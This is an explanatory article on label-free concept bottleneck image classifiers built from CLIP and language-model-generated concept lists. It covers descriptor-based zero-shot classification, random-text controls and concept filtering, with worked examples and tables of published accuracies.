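# Label-free concept bottlenecks: image classifiers built from CLIP and generated concept lists

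## Concept bottlenecks, CLIP and the removal of human labels

A concept bottleneck model is an image classifier that first scores an image on a list of named concepts, such as "yellow belly" or "striped wings", and then picks a class from those scores alone. Someone who doubts the answer can inspect the scores, whereas an ordinary deep network offers little to inspect because the numbers its layers compute have no names. Label-free versions, which appeared from 2022 onward, do not need people to mark which concepts appear in which images. Typically, a language model supplies the concept names, and CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, supplies the scores.

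### The original model

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea of a concept bottleneck to systems from 2009 that recognised faces and animals from their attributes. End-to-end networks soon became more accurate than those systems. The paper introduced a simple way to give a modern network such a bottleneck. One part of the model, g, turns an image x into k concept scores, and a second part, f, turns those scores into a prediction, so the whole model is f(g(x)) and f never receives the image itself. To build g, Koh and colleagues resized one layer of an existing network to k units and added a training penalty whenever a unit's output differed from the human label for its concept.

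They tried this on two tasks. One was grading the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other was identifying which of 200 species a bird belongs to from 112 attributes of its plumage and shape. They also compared three ways of training. In the independent version, f learns from the human concept labels. In the sequential version, g is trained first and f then learns from g's output. In the joint version, both are trained together, with a setting that controls how much concept errors count relative to class errors.

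Adding the bottleneck did little harm to accuracy. On the x-rays, the sequential and joint models did slightly better than a standard network, with a typical error of 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.441 for the standard network. On the birds, the standard network got 17.5% of test images wrong, the joint model 19.9%, and the other two bottleneck models about 24%. All three bottleneck models for birds disagreed with the concept labels only about 3% of the time.

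In exchange, the design was meant to let people read and correct the model's decisions. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can overwrite that one score and let f recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concept values with true ones, and correcting just two concepts per x-ray reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The benefit depended on each score measuring the concept it was named after. They trained one joint model with so much weight on grade accuracy that its concept scores drifted from the true concepts, and substituting the true values made its grades slightly worse.

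### What the labels cost

Koh and colleagues themselves listed the need for concept labels during training as a drawback. Their bird data came from *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, for which Wah, Branson and colleagues collected 11,788 photographs. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, filled in 312 yes-or-no attributes for each photograph, about 3.7 million judgements in total.

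All that labour still produced noisy labels, even though human labels are the usual standard for judging concept scores. A single crowdworker with no expertise in birds judged each image, and one worker might call a belly rufous that another called red. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If workers had marked "black wings" on more than half of the crow photographs, every crow photograph received that label. They then kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species shared. The vote removes noise, but it also assigns black wings to a crow whose wings are out of view. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the voted labels with the original per-image ones and found that they agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. The best classifier they trained on the per-image labels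 alone named the right species 37.5% of the time.

Most image collections have no concept labels. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) could not run the original method as a comparison on most of their datasets because they lacked these labels. They instead kept a pretrained network (the backbone) frozen and learned each concept from a separate annotated collection, using 50 pairs of images per concept. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, warn that a concept may look different in the borrowed images than in the ones the classifier has to handle. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tried a method that needed no annotated images. They took concept names from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts such as "a cat has whiskers", and used CLIP to connect the names to the images.

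### How CLIP compares an image with a text

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying texts from the internet. CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers) and a text encoder that turns text into a vector of the same length. Because the two vectors are in the same space, one can measure how closely their directions match.

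The measure is the cosine of the angle between them. For an image vector u and a text vector v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u. Take u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3). The dot product is 12 + 12 = 24, each vector has length 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Vectors at right angles have a cosine of 0, and opposite vectors −1. In practice one scales every vector to length 1 first, after which the dot product is already the cosine. Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

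CLIP trains on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. It computes the cosine similarity between every image and every text in the batch, roughly a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are true pairs. The training objective is to pick the matching text for each image from all the texts in the batch, and the matching image for each text. Training adjusts the encoders to raise the similarity of true pairs and lower that of the rest.

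This objective depends only on how the cosines in a batch compare, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves the training loss unchanged. A cosine used as a concept score is therefore not a probability. A score of 0.25 between a photograph and "yellow belly" has to be compared with the scores other photographs get for the same phrase. Radford and colleagues also found CLIP weak at counting objects, classifying satellite images and detecting tumours in tissue, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues judged it less reliable on specialist concepts such as the "blue whitish veils" that dermatologists look for in skin lesions. A bottleneck that takes its scores from CLIP is likely to have the same weaknesses.

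### Letting models write and score the concepts

In a label-free concept bottleneck, a language model proposes the concepts, CLIP scores each image on each concept, and a linear layer learns to predict the class from the scores. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) used nearly this method in *Language in a Bottle*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to describe each class, cut the sentences into short phrases, selected a subset as concepts, and used the dot product of CLIP's image and text vectors as the concept score. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) added a step that trains other backbones to reproduce CLIP's scores, so the classifier can use a different image encoder.

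"Label-free" refers only to concept labels. Training still requires class labels, such as which images show goldfinches, but most image datasets already have these, and not having to label concepts saves a lot of work. Oikarinen and colleagues built a model with 4,505 concepts for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million training images, and report that no full training run took longer than about 20 hours on a single graphics processor. *AnyBottle* (2026) is motivated by the concern that annotation-free bottlenecks typically use vocabularies too large for anyone to inspect.

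### A worked example

Suppose a classifier separates goldfinches from cardinals using three concepts. The numbers in this example are invented. A goldfinch photograph has a CLIP cosine similarity of 0.28 with "yellow belly". Across the training images, similarity to that phrase averages 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.03, so the photograph's normalised score is (0.28 − 0.22) / 0.03 = 2.0. The same calculation gives −1.0 for "red feathers" and 0.4 for "pointed crest". The linear layer has learned a weight for each concept in each class, and each concept contributes its score times its weight for that class.

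| Concept | Score | Goldfinch weight | Contribution | Cardinal weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow belly | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Red feathers | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Pointed crest | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| **Total** | | | **3.3** | | **−2.6** |

Goldfinch has the highest score, and the contributions to that score explain the prediction. The yellow belly counted most in favour, the absence of red feathers counted slightly in favour, and a faint hint of a crest counted against. Oikarinen and colleagues read their models this way. For one photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, "a red head" made the largest contribution, and the absence of "a rosy breast" also counted in favour.

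A photo of a cardinal among yellow autumn leaves might score 2.0 for "yellow belly", 1.0 for "red feathers" and 0.4 for "pointed crest". The totals are then 2.3 for goldfinch and −0.6 for cardinal, so the model wrongly picks goldfinch. A person who looks at the picture can see that the belly is not yellow and set that score to zero. The totals become −0.7 for goldfinch and 1.4 for cardinal, which changes the answer to cardinal. Oikarinen and colleagues show a real case from ImageNet in which their model classified a kitchen strainer as a poke bonnet, and changing the score for "a hat" from 2.70 to 0 gave the right answer.

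### Three questions about the same model

Whether a reader can understand the classifier from a table like the one above depends on the answers to three separate questions.

Ordinary accuracy measures how often the model predicts the right class, and any dataset with class labels can be used to measure it. Concept accuracy measures whether each concept score is right, which requires an independent record of which concepts each image shows. An explanation is faithful if the model detected the concepts it names and those concepts influenced the model's decision.

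In a linear bottleneck, the concept scores certainly affect the decision, because each class total is computed only from them, but the concept names may not describe what the scores measure. For example, a photograph of a goldfinch might score high on "yellow belly" because CLIP's encoder responded to thistle, where goldfinches like to perch. The class would be right and the belly would be yellow, but the explanation would give the wrong reason. Researchers call it leakage when concept scores carry information about the class beyond what the concept names mean.

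Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, found that bottlenecks with machine-made concept labels often predict the class well from inaccurate concepts. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, report over 85% accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet with random strings as the concepts. High concept accuracy can also mislead. As Saralajew and colleagues note, when every image of a species carries the same attribute labels, a model that recognises the species can predict every attribute perfectly without detecting any of them in the image.

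### The datasets

The same few image datasets recur throughout this literature. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs of everyday things in 10 and 100 classes, with 50,000 training images each. CUB, the bird dataset, has 200 species, 312 annotated attributes and only about 5,900 training images. Places365 contains scenes in 365 categories, such as mountains with and without snow. ImageNet covers 1,000 categories, mostly objects and animals.

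Of these datasets, only CUB has human labels for a full set of concepts on every image, which is why much of the debate about concept accuracy relies on bird images. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that some CUB images also appear in ImageNet, so a backbone pretrained on ImageNet may have been trained on part of the CUB test set.

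## Zero-shot classification with generated descriptions, and the random-word control

The simplest way to use generated concepts leaves out the linear layer and needs no training. CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing it with one sentence per class, such as "A photo of a hen.", and picking the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled images from the dataset. A language model can add details of what each class looks like to the sentences, which usually raises accuracy by a point or two. Adding random words instead raises it by about as much, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the details.

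### Averaging over descriptors

Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3 which features help distinguish each class in a photo. They started its answer with a hyphen so that it would write a bulleted list. For a hen, the list includes two legs, a small body, and red, brown or white feathers. They put each item, or descriptor, into a prompt of the form "a hen, which has two legs". They kept the class name in the prompt because many descriptors are relative. For example, a mouse's "long tail" is shorter than an elephant's "short tail".

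The score of class c for an image x is the average similarity over the class's prompts:

s(c, x) = (1 / |D(c)|) Σ φ(d, x), summed over every d in D(c),

where D(c) is the set of descriptors for the class, |D(c)| is how many there are, and φ(d, x) is the CLIP similarity between the image and the prompt containing d. The class with the largest s wins. Dividing by the number of descriptors lets classes have lists of different lengths, and a hen whose legs are out of view loses only part of its score.

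Take a photograph of a hen and two classes, with invented similarities:

| Prompt | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|
| a hen, which has two legs | 0.27 |
| a hen, which has red, brown or white feathers | 0.31 |
| a hen, which has a small body | 0.29 |
| a duck, which has webbed feet | 0.20 |
| a duck, which has brown feathers | 0.32 |

The average similarity is 0.29 for the hen prompts and 0.26 for the duck prompts, so the classifier predicts hen. The individual similarities are also supposed to explain the prediction, in this case by showing that the feathers counted most.

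Menon and Vondrick report that descriptors raised ImageNet accuracy from 58.46% to 62.97% with CLIP's ViT-B/32 image encoder. The gain was 5.1 points on EuroSAT, which contains satellite images, and 0.6 points on the CUB birds. However, their baseline was the bare class name, which is a weak prompt. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, got 62.01% on ImageNet with the same encoder just by writing "A photo of a" before the name. When Menon and Vondrick used the 80 templates that Radford and colleagues had hand-written for ImageNet with both methods, the descriptors' advantage shrank to 0.39 points.

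### Whole sentences instead of phrases

In *What does a platypus look like?*, Pratt, Covert and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write full sentences describing each class, a method they call CuPL (Customized Prompts via Language models). For ImageNet, they asked GPT-3 five questions about each class and sampled ten answers to each, for a total of 50 sentences per class, such as "A tree frog looks like a small frog with large eyes."

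CuPL averages the sentences' vectors and compares the image with the result, whereas Menon and Vondrick compare the image with each descriptor and average the similarities. If the image vector u and the text vectors t₁, …, tₙ all have length 1, the average of the cosines is u · t̄, where t̄ is the mean of the text vectors. CuPL's score is u · t̄ / ‖t̄‖. The two scores differ only by the factor ‖t̄‖, which is smaller for a class whose sentence vectors point in more varied directions. In both methods, the descriptions affect the classification only through one average vector per class, but Menon and Vondrick's version lets a reader see each descriptor's similarity to the image.

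With a larger encoder, ViT-L/14, CuPL scored 76.69% on ImageNet, compared with 75.54% for the hand-written templates. Over fifteen datasets, CuPL averaged 74.80% and the templates 73.43%. The largest gain was on the Describable Textures Dataset (DTD), from 55.20% to 61.70%. Menon and Vondrick's phrases scored 75.00% on ImageNet with the same encoder, slightly below the templates, and Pratt and colleagues suspect that the rigid list format lowered their score.

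Better language models have helped unevenly since then. *microCLIP* (2025) reported higher average accuracy with GPT-4o descriptions than with CuPL's GPT-3 sentences, including a 1.8-point gain on aircraft. *[CLS] and [EOS] Tokens are not Enough for CLIP-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026), which studies classifiers that learn new classes in successive batches, replaced "A photo of a" and the class name with descriptions from GPT-5.4. Accuracy improved on several datasets but was comparable overall.

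### The class name stays in the prompt

None of these methods is a true concept bottleneck, because their prompts include the class name. A photograph can match "a hen, which has two legs" well because of the word "hen" alone, so a high similarity does not show that CLIP detected legs.

The descriptors are of little use without the class name. *Evolving Interpretable Visual Classifiers with Large Language Models* (Chiquier, Mall and Vondrick, 2024) tested GPT-3's descriptors on five families of similar species, such as lichens and wrasses, with five or six species in each. Accuracy averaged 29.6% with the species names in the prompts and 21.7% without them, while guessing would give about 19%. *MADS* (2025), a paper on classifying images from encyclopedia articles, also criticises description-based CLIP methods for relying heavily on class names.

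Descriptors matter more when CLIP was not trained on the name. Menon and Vondrick added a few pictures of the game Wordle and of the Ever Given, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, to 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Wordle and the ship both became famous after CLIP's training. For each, searching with descriptors put all the added pictures in the top ten. Searching with the name found no pictures of Wordle and one of the ship, which had its name painted on the side.

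### Random descriptors, then random characters

Roth and colleagues noticed that many GPT-3 descriptors were ambiguous or described things that are not visible in an image, and tested whether the descriptors' content mattered. They first pooled all the descriptors for a dataset, drew a handful at random, and attached the same handful to every class. A waffle and a sushi roll would then have identical descriptors, which could not help distinguish them. Over eight datasets with ViT-B/32, plain CLIP averaged 57.34% accuracy and CLIP with the GPT-3 descriptors averaged 58.56%. The shared random descriptors averaged 58.16%, or 58.29% with twice as many.

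WaffleCLIP drops the language model and fills the descriptor slot with random words ("foot loud") or random characters ("jmhj, !J#m"), roughly matched in length to the dataset's class names. Each class gets the same 30 strings, and the results are averages over seven random draws.

| Image encoder | CLIP | GPT-3 descriptors | Random words and characters | CLIP with a broad concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
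| ViT-B/32 | 57.34 | 58.56 | 58.57 | 58.96 |
| ViT-L/14 | 67.34 | 69.14 | 68.95 | 68.32 |
| ResNet50 | 52.51 | 54.77 | 54.20 | 53.80 |

On the other two encoders, GPT-3's descriptors score 0.2 and 0.6 points higher than random text, so random text recovers most of the gain on every encoder and all of it on ViT-B/32. When Roth and colleagues added datasets of flowers, aircraft and cars, random text scored slightly higher than the descriptors on ViT-B/32 (56.31% against 56.05%). On cars, the GPT-3 descriptors were worse than no descriptors (57.08% against 58.54%). Roth and colleagues suggest that this is because different BMW models receive the same generic BMW descriptors, which make their vectors more similar.

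### Why averaging over noise helps

Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging. Any single prompt represents its class slightly inaccurately, and averaging over many variants cancels some of the error.

A simplified model shows how this can work. Suppose the text vector for class c with descriptor d is a sum of three parts,

t(c, d) = a(c) + b(d) + e(c, d),

where a(c) belongs to the class, b(d) belongs to the descriptor, and e(c, d) is a quirk of that particular combination. If every class has the same descriptors, the average of the b(d) terms adds the same amount to every class's score and cannot change which class wins. The quirks differ from prompt to prompt, so they partly cancel. What remains is a cleaner estimate of a(c), even if the descriptors are gibberish. A single "A photo of a hen." keeps its quirk in full.

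The model also fits an experiment in which Roth and colleagues added random noise to CLIP's text vectors instead of to the words. Small amounts of noise left accuracy at CLIP's ordinary level, and larger amounts reduced it. Noise centred on the original vector averages out to that same vector and so preserves its quirk, whereas rewording the prompt produces new quirks that can offset the old one.

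Another test replaced the average with the maximum, so that each class's score came only from its best-matching descriptor. In the hen example above, this changes the answer to duck, because the highest single similarity is the 0.32 for "a duck, which has brown feathers". Over eleven datasets, accuracy with GPT-3's descriptors fell from 56.05% to 54.74%, just below plain CLIP's 55.01%. Roth and colleagues argue that if the descriptors' meaning were helping, picking the most suitable one should have helped too. This doesn't entirely follow, because two legs and brown feathers together are better evidence of a hen than either alone. Menon and Vondrick explain their own preference for the mean in the same way. But their numbers are hard to use, because the accuracies they published for the maximum are identical, on all four encoders, to those in another of their tables for descriptions taken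 from the WordNet dictionary.

Thirty of the usual 80 hand-written prompt templates, such as "A tattoo of a {class}.", averaged 55.58% on the eleven datasets, less than WaffleCLIP's 56.31%.

Uninformative text may help in other ways. Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024), in *If CLIP Could Talk*, trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write descriptions that CLIP scores as similar to photographs of the class. On a dataset of 102 flower species, CLIP's accuracy rose from 63.31% with the 80 standard templates to 73.65% with the new descriptions. Yet 45% of those descriptions contained no information about the flower, and 64% of the informative ones described something other than its appearance. A typical uninformative description resembled web-page text, like "Click to enlarge photo of". CLIP learned from web captions, so such wording may make a prompt more similar to photographs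 in general.

Higher accuracy is therefore poor evidence that descriptors describe anything. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) starts from the same concern and proposes two additional measures, one of which captures how a set of descriptors relates to CLIP's training text.

### Broad concepts

Roth and colleagues found a better use for the language model. They gave GPT-3 a dataset's class names, asked what the names had in common, and put the answer in the prompt, as in "A photo of a food: a waffle." This can resolve ambiguous names. In a dataset of pets, for example, adding the word "breed" makes it clear that "boxer" means a dog.

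Adding the broad concept to the prompt raised plain CLIP's accuracy from 57.34% to 58.96% on ViT-B/32, more than GPT-3's descriptors did, although it applied to only five of the eight datasets. For the other three, GPT-3 produced a concept as vague as "object", so Roth and colleagues left the prompts unchanged. Combining the concept with random strings gave 59.47%. On ViT-L/14, the concept added only 0.2 points to WaffleCLIP's accuracy, perhaps because a stronger model is already better at distinguishing the senses of a word.

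They also swapped concepts between datasets. For pets and food, the right word clearly beat every wrong one. For satellite images, "land use" raised accuracy from 40.78% to 48.86%, but "food" raised it to 47.81%. For birds, "land use" did slightly better than "bird". So even here, some of the improvement comes from having an extra word in the prompt, whatever it means.

### Signs that the content of descriptors matters

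The content of descriptors has some effect on CLIP's accuracy. When Roth and colleagues gave each class another class's list, using ViT-B/32, average accuracy over the eight datasets fell from 58.56% to 55.03%, below plain CLIP. Accuracy was 56.82% when each class had its own random set of descriptors, and 58.02% with five times as many. In the simplified model, the b(d) terms no longer cancel once classes have different descriptors, and a whole list written for another class consistently favors the wrong class.

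Swapping the lists lowered accuracy by about five points on scenes and on textures, but not on birds, where accuracy was 52.52% with swapped lists and 52.47% with the right ones. CLIP evidently gets little from GPT-3's descriptions of bird species, which is a concern because the field relies so much on bird images.

Textures are the best case for real descriptors, which beat random strings on DTD with all three encoders, by 0.8 points on ViT-B/32, 2.7 on ViT-L/14 and 1.8 on ResNet50. CuPL also had its largest gain on DTD. Texture classes have names such as "meshed" and "stained", and a description may add more useful information to these than to a name such as "hen".

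GPT-3's descriptors also change more individual predictions than random strings do. Roth and colleagues counted how many images switched from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, when they added each kind of text to plain CLIP. GPT-3's descriptors flipped more images in both directions, even on datasets where random strings were more accurate. Combining the two kinds of text also raised accuracy on ViT-L/14 to 69.53%, from 68.95% with random strings alone. Roth and colleagues still describe generated descriptors as mostly a different form of structured noise. Adding text can change a prediction even if CLIP doesn't find the feature that the text names.

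Pratt and colleagues looked for that link directly. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides credit for a result among its contributors, to measure how much each region of an image contributed to the correct class, first with CuPL's sentences and then with the standard templates. Parts that the sentences mentioned often, such as the head of a Japanese spaniel, tended to contribute more with CuPL. In one example, the sentences for "tree frog" mentioned eyes ten times, and the frog's eyes contributed much more with CuPL than without it. This is the most direct evidence from these early papers that CLIP can match a description to the right part of an image. However, it is a correlation, limited to animals and objects with labelled parts, and it does not show how much of CuPL's accuracy gain comes from this effect.

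### Taking the averaging effect away

Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, designed a test in which rewording the class name cannot help. Each class gets a single prompt containing its name, such as "An image of apple pie.", and all its other descriptions appear without the name, such as "crispy brown crust". If a class has m such descriptions, its score is

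s(c, x) = [w · φ(name, x) + (1/m) Σ φ(dⱼ, x)] / (m + 1),

where w sets how much the name counts relative to the descriptions. Since the name appears only once, there are no variants of it to average over.

They also suspected that GPT-3's descriptions often fail to separate similar classes. "Is a seabird" is true of an albatross and a penguin, while "sailing through the air" fits only the albatross. So they developed a way to choose better descriptions for each image:

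1. Compute the average similarity between every description in a large pool and some labelled training images of each class.
2. Use the class names alone to find the few classes CLIP considers most likely for the new image, usually three.
3. For each of these candidates, select the descriptions (five in the main test) whose average similarity is highest relative to the other candidates.
4. Rescore the candidates with the selected descriptions.

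The results below use ViT-B/32 and the best value of w for each method and dataset. "Shuffled" means Ma and colleagues assigned GPT-3's descriptions to classes at random.

| Dataset | CLIP | GPT-3 descriptions | Shuffled | Selected from GPT-3's | Selected from a random pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61.87 | 61.99 | 61.88 | 62.57 | 62.18 |
| CUB | 51.69 | 51.79 | 52.00 | 53.80 | 52.31 |
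| EuroSAT | 40.92 | 43.31 | 41.46 | 49.89 | 40.82 |
| Places365 | 39.01 | 39.91 | 38.98 | 42.64 | 40.44 |
| DTD | 43.09 | 43.09 | 43.24 | 47.23 | 44.73 |
| Flowers | 62.81 | 62.97 | 62.81 | 66.37 | 66.12 |

GPT-3's own assignments are hardly better than shuffled ones, except on satellite images and, by a smaller margin, scenes. This supports Roth and colleagues, because most of the benefit disappears once averaging over the name is impossible. Selected descriptions beat GPT-3's assignments by 0.6 to 6.6 points. Ma and colleagues conclude that CLIP benefits from the meaning of descriptions if someone chooses the right ones.

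In the last column, selecting from a random pool gave almost the whole gain on flowers but none on satellite images, which complicates that conclusion. The selection step needs labelled images, from 20 per class for flowers to 1,000 for EuroSAT. With those, it can find text that separates two classes in CLIP's space whether or not the text describes them. For some flowers it chose a phrase about flowers, "colorful flowers, but not bright red", but for one image of a stained surface it chose "Curved teardrop shapes". The same problem is more severe in trained bottlenecks, where the final layer can learn a weight for every random word.

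Ma and colleagues also set w to zero, so the class name no longer counted in the score. On ImageNet, GPT-style descriptions without selection then got 11.65%, shuffled ones 0.08% and selected ones 50.10%. On the birds, the figures were 3.47%, 0.43% and 41.53%. These descriptions came from Llama 3, an open language model from Meta. The selected descriptions had an easier task, because they were used only to choose among three candidates already picked out using the class names. Guessing among three would be right up to a third of the time, whereas guessing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes would be right about 0.1% of the time, close to the 0.08% for shuffled descriptions.

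Repeating the maximum test with class names back in every prompt gives a fairer sign of whether the descriptions' meaning matters. Taking the maximum over selected descriptions beat averaging over GPT-3's original ones on five of seven datasets, by 3.2 points on the birds and 9.8 on satellite images. Averaging cannot explain these gains, because taking the maximum involves none. The maximum still lost on ImageNet and a newer version of it. With the usual averaging, five selected descriptions per class got 61.59% on ImageNet, while WaffleCLIP's random strings got 63.31%. Ma and colleagues suspect that varied backgrounds in ImageNet photographs make it hard to find descriptions that hold for a whole class.

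*Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, attributing its gains to choosing the most informative descriptions rather than just adding text. It compares its zero-shot results with those of plain CLIP and other text-based methods, including those of Menon and Vondrick and of Pratt and colleagues, but not with WaffleCLIP. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the gains come from the information in the descriptions or from averaging over multiple prompts.

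### Evolving descriptions with feedback from images

Selection is limited to descriptions a language model has already written. Two groups instead have the model revise its descriptions using feedback on how well they work.

Han, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs as Visual Explainers*, started with 30 GPT-4 descriptors per class and improved them over ten rounds. In each round, CLIP classified labelled images with the current descriptors, and GPT-4 received a list of the classes that CLIP confused. GPT-4 then wrote four new versions, each replacing 15 descriptors, and mixed them into a fifth. The most accurate version advanced to the next round. Over nine datasets with ViT-B/32, average accuracy reached 68.09%, compared with 61.69% for CLIP, 64.00% for WaffleCLIP and 64.62% for CuPL. Feedback also corrected misunderstandings. CuPL's sentences for "Prince of Wales feathers", a plant in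 the flower dataset, had described the prince's heraldic badge.

Han and colleagues point out that their method uses labels and so is not zero-shot, which makes the comparison with WaffleCLIP uneven. A search over random strings using the same labelled images would be a better control. Still, the evolved descriptors also worked on encoders not used in the search. On flowers, descriptors evolved with ViT-B/32 raised ViT-L/14's accuracy from 75.96% to 81.73%, so the gain did not depend only on quirks of ViT-B/32.

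Chiquier and colleagues went further and removed the class names from both the CLIP prompts and the language model's input. Their method starts with random attributes for each unnamed class and measures how well each set separates the training images. It then prompts Llama 2 with several earlier sets, ordered by performance, to generate a better one. It keeps the new set if the classification error falls. The final score uses only the attributes, so this is a genuine bottleneck, though each class has its own list.

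On the five families of similar species, the evolved attributes averaged about 50% accuracy, compared with 29.6% for GPT-3's descriptors with the names included. The results for the five-species families are all even percentages, which suggests test sets of about 50 images, so small differences mean little, but a gap of 20 points is harder to dismiss. Showing Llama 2 only one earlier set of attributes instead of ten cut the average to about 32%, so the gain depended on letting it compare better and worse attempts.

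The evolved words are often sensible. For greenleaf manzanita, a shrub, early sets included "dark green leaves", but later sets dropped the colour because the related species have green leaves too. For squirreltail, a grass that grows in dry places, the search ended with the names of desert plants. Those words helped identify the photographs by their surroundings, but would mislead a reader who took them as a description of the grass.

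## Generating and filtering the concept list

In a trained bottleneck, all classes share one concept list that must exclude the class names, so a phrase such as "two legs" has to be useful without the word "hen" beside it. Researchers usually build the list by having a language model write far more phrases than they need, then removing the unsuitable ones with automatic rules. Published lists for bird images still contain phrases about birdsong and computer accessories. Such defects hardly affect classification accuracy, so high accuracy is weak evidence that a list is good.

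### Prompting for concepts

Oikarinen and colleagues gave GPT-3 three prompts for each class, asking in turn for:

- the features that matter most in telling what it is
- the things that usually surround it
- its superclasses, meaning the broader categories it belongs to

Each prompt opened with two worked examples to show GPT-3 the format. For a scuba diver, GPT-3's answers to the first prompt included "a wet suit", "flippers" and "a diving tank". Because the answers vary from run to run, Oikarinen and colleagues ran every prompt twice and pooled the results for all classes.

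The first prompt produces mostly parts and colours, and the third produces broad categories such as "animal". The second produces surroundings, which can help a classifier without describing the object. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reuses these prompts, and its worked example for a tench, a kind of fish, lists a net, a rod and a hook. A model could learn to recognise the tench by this fishing equipment. For the CUB birds, Oikarinen and colleagues used only the first prompt.

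LaBo, Yang and colleagues' method from *Language in a Bottle*, starts from whole sentences. They used five prompts about what a class looks like and its appearance, colour, pattern and shape, and collected 500 sentences per class, at a cost of about 20 cents. They then trained a smaller language model on 500 hand-annotated sentences to cut the text into phrases. For example, it would turn "The hen is brown and has a white chest" into "brown" and "white chest".

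### Five filters

Oikarinen and colleagues passed their raw list through five filters. They published every deletion for CIFAR-10, whose list started with 177 concepts.

| Deletes a concept if | Reason | Examples deleted | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is longer than 30 characters | Short concepts are easier to read and display | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Its similarity to a class name is above 0.85 | "A cat because it is a cat" explains nothing | "a cat", "cars", "vehicle" | 164 |
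| Its similarity to another concept is above 0.9 | Duplicates clutter explanations and slow down training | "4 wheels", "the ocean" | 154 |
| CLIP responds to it only weakly in the training images | The model cannot learn a concept that the images do not show | "a mechanic", "legs", "passengers" | 147 |
| The concept layer reproduces its CLIP scores poorly | The unit would not measure what its name promises | "a bed", "a wheel" | 142 |

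For the two similarity filters, Oikarinen and colleagues combined the cosine similarity from CLIP's text encoder with that from a general-purpose sentence encoder. The fourth filter averages a concept's five highest CLIP scores in the training set and removes the concept if the average is below a cutoff. The cutoff was 0.25 for the CIFAR datasets, 0.26 for CUB, and 0.28 for Places365 and ImageNet, because CLIP gives lower scores to CIFAR's small images and because top-five scores are higher in larger datasets. The fifth filter runs after the concept layer has been trained to reproduce CLIP's scores, and it removes concepts for which the layer's match with CLIP on held-out images is below 0.45. Oikarinen and colleagues chose most of these values by trial and error, looking for the most useful explanations.

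Some of the deletions are hard to defend. The fourth filter removed "legs" and "long legs" from the CIFAR-10 list, although many of the dataset's pictures show the legs of horses, deer and dogs. The fifth removed "a wheel", although two of the ten classes are cars and trucks. Both filters depend on CLIP's responses, so they can discard a good concept that CLIP recognises badly.

Accuracy barely changed when Oikarinen and colleagues removed the filters. On CIFAR-10 it was 86.26% with all five and 86.56% with none. On ImageNet it was 71.89% with all five, and removing any one filter changed accuracy by at most 0.04 points, except for the third, which deletes near-duplicates. Without that filter, the list grew from 4,380 to 6,515 concepts and accuracy fell to 70.90%. They suspect that the optimiser found a worse solution with so many concepts. They could not train an ImageNet model on the full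 9,087 concepts because they did not have enough memory.

The filters are meant to make the model small and readable, and the learned weights for CIFAR-10's "automobile" class show the benefit. Without filters, the three largest weights were for "cars", "car" and "a car", and the concept of a bed had a small positive weight. With filters, the largest weights were for four wheels and a steering wheel.

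### Selecting concepts for each class

LaBo keeps a fixed number of concepts per class, 50 by default, and chooses them with a formula. For one class, let S be all the candidate phrases and C the chosen ones. The score of C is

F(C) = α Σ D(c) + β Σ max φ(s, c),

where the first sum runs over every chosen concept c. The second sum runs over every candidate s in S and takes, for each, its similarity φ to the closest chosen concept. The weights α and β set the balance between the two terms.

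D(c) measures discriminability, meaning how strongly a concept c points to a few classes. Yang and colleagues average the CLIP similarity between c and the training images of each class, then divide by the total over all N classes to get shares p₁, …, p_N. D(c) = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is the negative entropy of these shares. It is 0 if one class has the whole share and −log N if all classes have equal shares.

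The second term rewards coverage, meaning that every candidate should be close to at least one chosen concept, as measured by the cosine between their CLIP text vectors. Once one phrase about yellow plumage has been chosen, a second adds almost nothing to this term because the first already covers the same candidates.

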